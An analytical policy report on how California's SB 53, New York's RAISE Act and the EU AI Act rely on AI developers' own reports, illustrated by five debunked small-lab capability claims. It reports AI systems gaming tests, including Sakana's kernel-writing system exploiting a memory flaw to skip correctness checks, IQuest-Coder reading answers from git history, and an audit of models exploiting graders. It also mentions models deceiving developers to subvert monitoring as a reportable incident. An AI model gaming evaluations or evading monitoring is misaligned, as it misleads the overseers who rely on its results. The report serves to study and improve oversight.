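# What debunked AI capability claims imply for rules that rely on developers' own reports

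## What do California and the EU take on a developer's word?

Most information about large artificial intelligence (AI) models comes from the companies that build them. These developers announce how well their models perform, run most of the safety tests and keep the records of how much computing power the training took. The first laws on the most capable models rely on developers to do most of the measuring and report the results. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Several small AI labs have announced results that independent testers could not reproduce. Those announcements were aimed at the market, whereas the laws are mainly about safety, so it is unclear how much the failures should lower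 a regulator's confidence in developers' reports.

A self-report is any statement a developer makes about its own model, tests, computing power or incidents that the reader has to take on trust. An overclaim makes a model look more capable than independent tests show, and is usually made to customers and investors. An understatement makes a model look less capable or less dangerous than it is, or its training look smaller than it was, and does the most damage when the reader is a regulator. "Misstatement" covers both, whether accidental or deliberate.

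### Four kinds of self-report

Claims about capabilities are mostly benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, used to score and compare models. The score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the test and determines the model's prompts, tools, number of attempts and grading method. A model that can try each problem many times and submit its best answer will usually beat the same model with a single attempt. Anyone who can query the model or download its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) can check a score on a public benchmark fairly easily by rerunning the test, provided the developer has described the harness and released the same version of the model it tested.

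Safety test results are harder to repeat. A developer may test whether its model can escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards against these risks work. It usually reports the results in a system card, a document it publishes with the model to describe tests and safeguards. To repeat these tests, an outsider may need a version of the model without safeguards, and the more sensitive test questions are often confidential. In those cases, only evaluators the developer gives access to and regulators with a legal right of access can do this.

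Both laws decide which companies they cover based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The finished model contains no record of that total, so confirmation has to come from another source, such as the cloud company that rented out the chips.

An incident that causes harm outside the company leaves victims, police reports and press coverage. But if a model evades its developer's monitoring during internal work, only employees are likely to know, so an outside check depends on one of them speaking up.

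### California: trust first, verify later

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the requirements that were dropped, including yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. After the veto, a state working group wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which first outlined the "trust but verify" approach.

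Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. A law that produces evidence eases this dilemma. Since companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. The statute is much less specific about verification than about what it entrusts to companies. It instructs the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but gives no agency the power to test a model or demand the data behind a summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

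California's enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

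| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with basic facts about the model | Every frontier developer | The public | At or before deployment |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
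| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part played by third parties | Large frontier developers | The public, in the transparency report | At or before deployment |
| Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

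A frontier developer with revenue below the $500 million threshold doesn't have to include test results in its transparency report. The report must contain only a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The statute requires the risk summaries only from large frontier developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them among the duties of all frontier developers.

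Large developers have many more obligations, but they set many of the terms themselves. Each must write a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of third-party assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. The law requires it to follow its own framework, so a company with a vague one has less to violate. No developer has to publish ordinary capability scores, and the reports cover capability only where it bears on catastrophic risk.

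The summaries condense the evidence further. Readers of the transparency report learn that the company assessed a risk, what it concluded and how far outsiders took part. The company may lawfully report that no outsiders were involved. Summaries about internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services each quarter, not to the public, and both they and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

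California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It lists four events: tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether an episode meets that description, and is often the only one able to.

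Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute gives officials no routine way to inspect that text. A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to all these documents, and large developers can be fined for violating it.

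The law doesn't require frontier developers to tell the state how much compute they used, or even that they have crossed the 10^26 threshold, so each company works out for itself whether the law applies. The legislature evidently saw this problem, since it told the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

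New York has adopted nearly the same system as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The two laws differ in supervision. New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, a phrase absent from the California text. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. To set its own timetable for the internal-use summaries, a company needs the agreement of the supervising office, a new unit in the Department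 of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with that office, naming their owners and contact persons, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office may also write rules that require further reports, so New York could ask for more detail without a new statute.

### The EU: notification, documentation and the Model Report

The AI Act sets two tiers of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that place such models on the EU market under their own name. All providers must provide documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk, a class meant for the most advanced models, must also assess and limit those risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold for the lower tier at about 10^23 training operations,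 for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the procedure, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or of learning that its model will meet it. Companies allocate computing power long before training ends, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes the method behind it. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent, in the provider's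 "best judgement". A provider could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 operations when the true total is 10.4 × 10^24, which is over the threshold.

A provider above the threshold can try to get out of the upper tier by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission wants such arguments to include actual or forecast benchmark results. Because a low score helps the provider's case, a developer that advertises a strong result to customers may have reason to submit a weak one to the Commission. The procedure has some protection against this. The provider bears the burden of proof, existing or planned safeguards do not count as an argument, and the Commission can reverse a favourable decision that rested on incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier without a notification from the provider.

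The EU's most ordinary self-report is the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must keep an up-to-date record of how they trained and tested a model and what the evaluations found. They hand it over only on request, either to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with weights and other details public, are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

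Providers must also give companies that build products on their model information about its capabilities and limitations. Those companies use the model every day and have a commercial interest in noticing when it falls short of its description. They can complain to the European Commission, which opened its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) in July 2026.

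CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties in general terms. Independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice for the Commission, which companies may sign to demonstrate compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed. A company that declines must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

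The central document under the code is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls these reports "basically system cards", though they must contain much more than a typical summary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the company to explain why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The company must also supply all evaluation results relevant to those risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must describe what it did to draw out the model's best performance, because a test run with little effort produces a low score that understates the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office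 asks. Officials can therefore read some of what the model wrote, which nobody can do with a California summary.

A company sends the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months, unless little has changed. The code also provides for independent external evaluators, and a company that used none has to justify not using them.

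The European Commission's code sets a faster schedule for incident reports than California does, and it covers more kinds of incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The clock starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model helped cause the incident. Companies have five days to report stolen model weights, whether or not anyone was injured. They also commit to looking for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, which outsiders can consult too.

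All of this is still the company's own account, but in Europe the European Commission can now test it. The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, order measures to reduce risk and impose fines. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with providers since 2025, and keeps its formal powers for problems the dialogues don't resolve.

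### Which models cross the thresholds

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four. The European Commission gives the same formula with P in place of N and recommends it for some large dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

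Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 63 percent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 6 percent of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer must provide the ordinary documentation in the EU, because the figure is far above 10^23, but it has no obligations under California's SB 53.

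The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. With the values its guidelines use for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent use), the model in the example needs about 3.5 million chip-hours, or some 4,000 chips running for five weeks. The two methods use different records, so a false figure in one would conflict with an honest figure in the other.

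The compute estimate depends heavily on D, the number of training tokens. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters, but the weights don't record the number of tokens, so that figure remains a self-report. At 70 billion parameters, the model would cross the EU threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. A company that trained on 25 trillion and reported 15 trillion would therefore drop out of the upper tier.

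The formula also covers only the main training run, but the laws count more. California includes later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The European Commission adds the computing power used to generate private synthetic training data, so a company that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count all 100. The Commission leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Because of that last exclusion, a small model can acquire abilities from a very large one and still have a low compute figure.

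### Companies that fine-tune somebody else's model

Many small labs fine-tune a downloaded model with public weights instead of training one from scratch. Under the European Commission's criterion, such a lab becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level.

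Under the rule, a fine-tuner's duties depend on another company's self-report, because the fine-tuner has to know how much compute the original training used. If it does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead, set at a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. A fine-tuner that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case the modified model is also classed as having systemic risk, and the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

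California's wording is less settled. When California measures a model against the 10^26 threshold, it counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. A model just below the threshold could become a frontier model if someone else trained it a little more. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the more natural reading, a fine-tuner that inherited nearly all of the compute is not a frontier developer, even if its product is a frontier model. The opposite reading is also possible, because the provision on counting does not specify who must have paid for the original run.

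The reporting rules make no practical difference to most small labs. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, less than 0.01% of the original training. A lab that did this and then announced record benchmark scores would owe no report on its model under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

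## What happened when small labs' capability claims were checked?

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the New York startup HyperWrite (also known as OthersideAI), made Reflection 70B by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose weights Meta gives away. In September 2024 he called it "the world's top open-source model". Outside testers contradicted him within two days. In four later cases, from February 2025 to June 2026, outsiders also could not confirm a headline figure, though the reasons differed considerably.

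### Reflection 70B

According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer said Reflection 70B beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks, and promised a larger, better version for the following week. He credited reflection tuning, a method that trains a model to draft an answer, look for mistakes in it and write a corrected version. The training data and the benchmark scores both came from Glaive AI, a startup founded by Sahil Chaudhary, who had passed the scores to Shumer. Shumer later disclosed that he had invested a small amount in Glaive.

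Shumer announced Reflection 70B on 5 September. Two days later Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, published its own result for the publicly downloadable weights on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. VentureBeat (2024) reported that the model scored the same as Llama 3 70B and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B, the newer model that Shumer said he had improved. Another outsider compared the weights directly and concluded that Shumer had probably started from the older Llama 3.

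Shumer replied the same day that something had gone wrong during the upload. He said the public files were a mixture of several models and that the version on the company's own servers did better. He gave a few people private access to that version through an API, which accepts questions and returns only the model's answers. On 8 September Artificial Analysis reported that the private version performed impressively, though still below the announced scores, but that it could not verify which model it had tested. It also asked why HyperWrite had published a different version instead of releasing the better weights. HyperWrite did upload new weights, but The Decoder reports that they scored significantly worse than the private version.

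By then some users suspected that the API was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its answers sometimes left out the word "Claude", and it seemed to split text into tokens the way another company's model would. One user on X publicly accused Shumer of fraud. On Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, the user gileneo (2024) repeated the charge in *Report* and started a long argument. A defender of the model ran the downloaded weights and could not reproduce any of the suspicious behaviour. Others replied that they would expect this if the API was serving a different model.

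The same thread contains a more careful test by a user called Kristoph, who ran a later version, hosted by the cloud company Hyperbolic Labs, on eight subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Reflection 70B scored within one or two percent of Llama 3.1 70B in seven subjects and three percent better in mathematics, which suggests that reflection tuning had achieved very little.

Shumer apologised on 10 September, writing "I got ahead of myself when I announced this project," but did not supply corrected weights. Chaudhary admitted he had not been able to reproduce the scores he gave Shumer, denied having served another company's model, and promised an investigation.

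He published his post-mortem in early October, along with weights, training data, training scripts and test code. It blamed a bug in the code that ran the benchmarks, which mishandled responses from an external API and inflated some results, notably on the two mathematics tests. VentureBeat printed the new scores beside the old ones:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Announced in September (%) | Re-run in October (%) |
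|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 89.9 | 90.94 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 91 | 89.02 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 99.2 | 95.22 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 90.13 | 87.63 |

The bug is a plausible cause of the nine-point fall on MATH. It can't have caused the low MMLU score that Artificial Analysis found in September, because the re-run MMLU score is slightly higher than the announced one. Faulty files are the most likely cause of that low score. Chaudhary conceded that he and Shumer had released the model without checking that other people could download and run it.

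Several people who had followed the affair were not satisfied. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of Hyperbolic Labs, which had hosted the model, pointed out that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores, but his own figures showed that at least four had changed. The researcher Alexander Moini asked why it had taken a month to publish the weights. A Reddit user suggested that Chaudhary could have spent that month training a new model to call itself Claude, to make the earlier behaviour look innocent. Another found that the training data often contained "as an AI language model", a sign that much of it may have come from ChatGPT. Chaudhary's new scores were also self-reported, although this time he had published what others needed to check them. Shumer was still trying to reproduce them himself.

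### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese startup backed by the chip company Nvidia, made a claim about the speed of code written by its AI CUDA Engineer. The system used other companies' language models to write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics chip. It timed each batch of kernels, showed the models some of the fastest correct ones and asked for improvements.

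*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 20 February 2025) reports results on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 operations. In 186 of them, the new kernel was at least as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The median speedup was 1.52 times among those 186 operations and 1.34 times across all 250. Sakana AI's announcement instead emphasized a much larger figure, promising kernels 10 to 100 times faster for common operations (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

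Sakana had also released more than 17,000 of the kernels, so anyone with a suitable chip could time them. Users on X did so almost immediately. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed the discrepancy on an error in Sakana's code. Two days after the paper's date, Sakana posted a correction and credited the user @main_horse with testing the kernels. *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) preserves the correction. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana apologised and promised to revise the paper.

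*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a related weakness in KernelBench. The test code runs the reference kernel before the new one, so a new kernel can finish very quickly by fetching the reference's answer instead of calculating its own. Sakana knew about this danger before it published. Halfacree's original article mentions that the company had already thrown out early results because the system was reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run. Sakana fixed that problem but missed at least one other.

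David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that the real improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary of the story. The company's follow-up paper from September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), fits that estimate. It reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when tasks with known flaws were removed. Some kernels had achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The paper introduces a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs. Sakana AI now presents this work on its website under the new title.

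Those figures also show why the headline was so much worse than the median. A few cheating kernels barely move the median, but they tend to end up in a list of the most spectacular results.

### K2 Think

MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and the technology company G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning system built on a model with 32 billion parameters, on 9 September 2025. They said it outperformed leading models 20 times larger (MBZUAI and G42, 2025). The technical report, *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), gives it an average score of 67.99 percent on four sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 67.20 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 64.43 percent for DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.

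Researchers at ETH Zurich re-examined these results the same month. They objected that problems from one of the four test sets, Omni-MATH-HARD, were also in the training data, and that the comparison with other models was unfair. K2 Think had received extra help during the test, while some of the other models were run in weaker versions or with weaker settings.

Readers can check much of the second objection against the university's own report, which openly describes the help K2 Think received. For each problem, a separate language model writes a plan. K2 Think then produces three answers, and another model compares them in pairs and keeps the best. The 32 billion parameter count doesn't include those outside models. The rival models each answered once, without a planner or a judge.

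Cheng and colleagues also give K2 Think's scores without the help, though they do not combine them into an average. The four sets contain 30, 30, 30 and 173 problems, so the calculation is:

(30 × 86.26 + 30 × 77.72 + 30 × 66.46 + 173 × 56.74) / 263 = 63.6 percent

That is below DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It is also below Nvidia's Nemotron 32B, a model of the same size, which scored 65.78.

The claim to have beaten two much larger models also depends on Omni-MATH-HARD, the test set that ETH said had leaked into K2 Think's training data. That set supplies 173 of the 263 problems, so it accounts for about two thirds of the average. On the other three sets alone, K2 Think averages 81.9 percent even with its planner and three attempts, while the larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, average 85.4 and 86.0 percent.

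The programming section of the K2 Think report contains a plainer mistake. The text says K2 Think's score of 63.97 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is well ahead of the smaller GPT-OSS 20B's 42.20. But the report's own table lists GPT-OSS 20B at 73.22, and 42.20 is the score of the model on the next line. K2 Think was therefore about nine points behind GPT-OSS 20B, not almost 22 ahead. This looks like a copying error, and an attentive reader could have caught it.

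The leak was harder to find. ETH could look for it because MBZUAI had named the public training datasets it used. MBZUAI released a second version in January 2026, with 70 billion parameters and a different base model. *K2 Think V2* (2026) says that MBZUAI removed the test problems from the training data, and it cites an evaluation by Artificial Analysis alongside MBZUAI's own. It includes an unflattering result from that evaluation, a hallucination rate of 52 percent on one benchmark (down from 89 percent for its base model). The announcement does not mention the ETH critique, but the changes address its main complaint.

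### IQuest-Coder

IQuestLab belongs to Ubiquant, a hedge fund in Beijing, according to Clauday's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. At the start of January 2026, the lab released a family of programming models and reported that the best had solved 81.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a copy of the project and a description of the fault, and has to repair the code. That score would have put a 40-billion-parameter model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2 percent.

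Each project comes with a history of its changes, kept in a folder named .git. The projects' own programmers fixed these faults long ago, so a complete history contains the answer. To avoid this problem, before each test the research organisation Epoch AI deletes every change made after the fault was first reported, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. IQuestLab had used an outdated copy of the test environment that still contained the later changes, and its model sometimes looked them up.

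Users on X and Reddit worked this out within days, and a Hacker News discussion credits them with it. IQuestLab had published the trajectories, complete records of what the model did on every task, which showed the searches through the history. The lab reran the test in the official environment and, as aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* notes, published a corrected score of 76.2 percent, a drop of 26 problems out of 500. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), the project's public page, now gives the lower score and provides the test code and trajectories so that others can repeat the run.

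This was the smallest correction of the five and probably the best handled. The model still did well, but it did not beat Sonnet 4.5.

### SubQ

The most recent case is less clear-cut. Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, introduced its language model SubQ on 5 May 2026 and said a research version could handle 12 million tokens of text at once. The usual design compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Subquadratic says SubQ makes only the comparisons that matter, and that its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The company claimed this would save about 99.9 percent of the computation at 12 million tokens.

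The company released neither weights nor a technical paper, and gave only selected users early access. Cuth (2026), in *Real company. Unverified claims*, a critical review on a personal website, sorted the launch claims by who had confirmed them. An unnamed outside tester had verified two scores for the production version, the one meant for customers. One was 65.9 on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find and tell apart several similar items in a long text. The company reported 83.0 for its research version on the same test, without outside confirmation. Cuth treats the 17-point gap as a warning sign. The gap is weaker evidence than a failed replication, because the scores belong to different versions and both could be correct.

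Subquadratic ran each comparison only once, citing the cost, so how much the scores vary between runs is unknown. It also chose which models to compare SubQ with to suit each benchmark. The company advertised that SubQ outperformed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 on MRCR v2, compared with SubQ's verified 65.9, and Opus 4.7 was nearly six points ahead of SubQ on SWE-bench Verified.

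In mid-June the data company Appen published independent tests that confirmed part of the claimed gains. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reports that Appen tested only up to two million tokens. As of 20 June nobody had published a measurement at 12 million tokens.

The missing measurement doesn't refute the claim. If SubQ's computation really grows in proportion to length, a text six times longer needs six times as much, while the usual design would need 36 times as many comparisons. The saving at 12 million tokens should then be about six times the saving at two million. Appen's tests make that extrapolation more credible than it was in May, but they can't show that it holds. They are even weaker evidence that SubQ still finds the right passages in a text of that length, because a model that skips most comparisons may skip one it needed.

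An earlier startup, Magic.dev, announced a model with a claimed context window of 100 million tokens in August 2024 and raised more than $500 million. Twenty-one months later, Cuth found no sign that anyone outside the company had used or tested it. SubQ has already had more outside testing.

### Where the errors came from

Most of these cases had more than one cause, and different causes need different evidence to uncover.

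| Cause | Cases | What outsiders need to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test code | Reflection 70B, AI CUDA Engineer | The test code, or the outputs it graded |
| Test answers in the training data | K2 Think | The training data |
| Test answers in the test environment | IQuest-Coder | The environment, or records of each run |
| Uneven comparison | K2 Think, SubQ | The settings and number of attempts for every model |
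| Selective reporting | AI CUDA Engineer, K2 Think, SubQ | All the results, including the weaker ones |
| Tested model differs from the released one | Reflection 70B | Both versions, and proof of which one produced the scores |

Faulty test code is the most ordinary of these. Published errors tend to raise the lab's scores, though one might expect such mistakes to lower scores about as often. One reason is that teams look for bugs when a score is disappointing but are tempted to announce a record score. Another is that a system that generates thousands of attempts and keeps those with the best scores, as Sakana's did, will find any flaw in the test that raises the score. The same selection happens in training when a model is rewarded for passing tests.

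Most of these flaws come from the benchmarks, not from the small labs that use them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which a model works on a computer through text commands. Leading models given only the task description could pass 323 of the tasks (16 percent) by exploiting the grader. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that the problem is especially serious when the model can run code or use the internet. A developer can therefore run a public benchmark exactly as instructed and still report an inflated score.

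Even a lab that checks its training data for leaked test questions can't easily rule them out. Shumer said HyperWrite had checked Reflection 70B's training data for overlap with the test sets, and Chaudhary later reported no significant overlap. Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher quoted by The Decoder, explained that a lab can easily get round such checks by training on reworded test questions or on new ones that closely resemble them. He trusted only tests with questions the developer has never seen, and blind comparisons in which people vote on the answers.

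Uneven comparison and selective reporting can mislead without any false numbers. Every component of K2 Think's average may have been measured correctly, and the report disclosed the three attempts. Sakana included its modest median in its paper's summary. Careful readers could discount both headlines, but customers and journalists mostly see the headline. These two causes are also the hardest to correct afterwards, because there may be no wrong figure to withdraw.

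Releasing more material does not, however, settle whether a developer substituted one model for another. After Reflection 70B's developers published weights, anyone could test them, but those tests could not establish which model had produced the September scores or what had been running behind the private API.

How quickly outsiders detected problems depended mainly on what the lab had released. They took about two days for Reflection 70B and the AI CUDA Engineer and a few days for IQuest-Coder. All three labs had released the weights, the kernels or the trajectories. Outsiders could reach SubQ only through the company, and partial confirmation took about six weeks. The five cases are therefore a poor guide to how often labs overclaim, since a lab that publishes only a score may never be caught. Large companies have also had disputed scores, often for models whose weights they keep private.

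### Error or intent

Critics openly alleged fraud only over Reflection 70B, although some users on X compared SubQ with Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud. Cuth rejects that comparison on the evidence so far. In the case of the AI CUDA Engineer, the word "cheated" referred to the software. Nobody has produced evidence that Sakana's staff knew about the remaining exploit when they published, and they would have been unlikely to release 17,000 kernels if they had wanted to hide it. A commenter on Hacker News similarly argued that IQuestLab would hardly have published the trajectories that exposed the problem if it had meant to deceive. The leak of test problems into K2 Think's training data shows poor checking but could have been an honest mistake.

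Carelessness is much easier to establish. Shumer announced record scores that he had not measured himself, for files that neither he nor Chaudhary had properly tested. Chaudhary admitted that they should not have launched that way. Sakana had already caught its system cheating once, yet it published speedups of 50 times or more without finding out what caused them. Whether companies that are careless in these ways are also careless with their safety reports is a separate question.

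The accusation that Reflection 70B's API was actually Claude remains unproven. Chaudhary said he could reproduce some of the strange answers, had never used Anthropic's model or filtered words from the output, and had run the API on Glaive's own computers. He also said Shumer had no access to the code or the servers at the time. If so, Shumer could not have swapped in Claude himself or ruled out that someone else had.

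## Does a false marketing claim count against a safety report?

Several labs published figures about their own models that outsiders could not confirm, but this is weak evidence that the reports required by SB 53 and the AI Act will be wrong. Although those reports also consist of what developers say about their own models, expecting them to be wrong for that reason means generalising from small labs to the large companies that the laws mainly cover, and from advertising to official reporting. Even so, some of the faults that inflated the labs' scores could also hide a danger, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than an inflated score.

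### Different companies, different audiences

Most of the five labs are well below the compute thresholds, so their errors are evidence about companies that don't have to give regulators a safety report. The cases are also unrepresentative because volunteers test claims that attract attention, such as a small model supposedly beating much larger ones, and surprising claims like that are less likely to be true. Five failures would be alarming among ten comparable announcements but not among a thousand, and nobody has counted the announcements. The known cases therefore show that overclaims happen but don't give an error rate, even for small labs.

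Developers also have different reasons to mislead the market than to mislead a regulator. In *Reflection is cooked*, the blogger Xe Iaso writes that hype determines what an AI company is worth, and that benchmark scores help determine the hype. But a regulated developer whose model scores high on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge may have to add safeguards or delay a release, so it has a reason to understate the model's danger in a safety report. Exaggerating how well the safeguards work also makes the model look less dangerous, even though it may sound like advertising.

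Large companies' disclosures fit this pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, notes that evaluation results help companies market their products as more capable than their competitors'. The companies shared less about risks than about capabilities, scoring 32 percent on the risk section. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. However, a company can score low and still be truthful, because the index measures how much it discloses.

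A developer can't easily advertise a model as superb at finding software flaws and also report that it is a poor hacker, because anyone can compare the advertisement with the public transparency report. But this only protects against understating abilities that customers pay for. No company advertises help with biological weapons, so a low score there wouldn't contradict its marketing.

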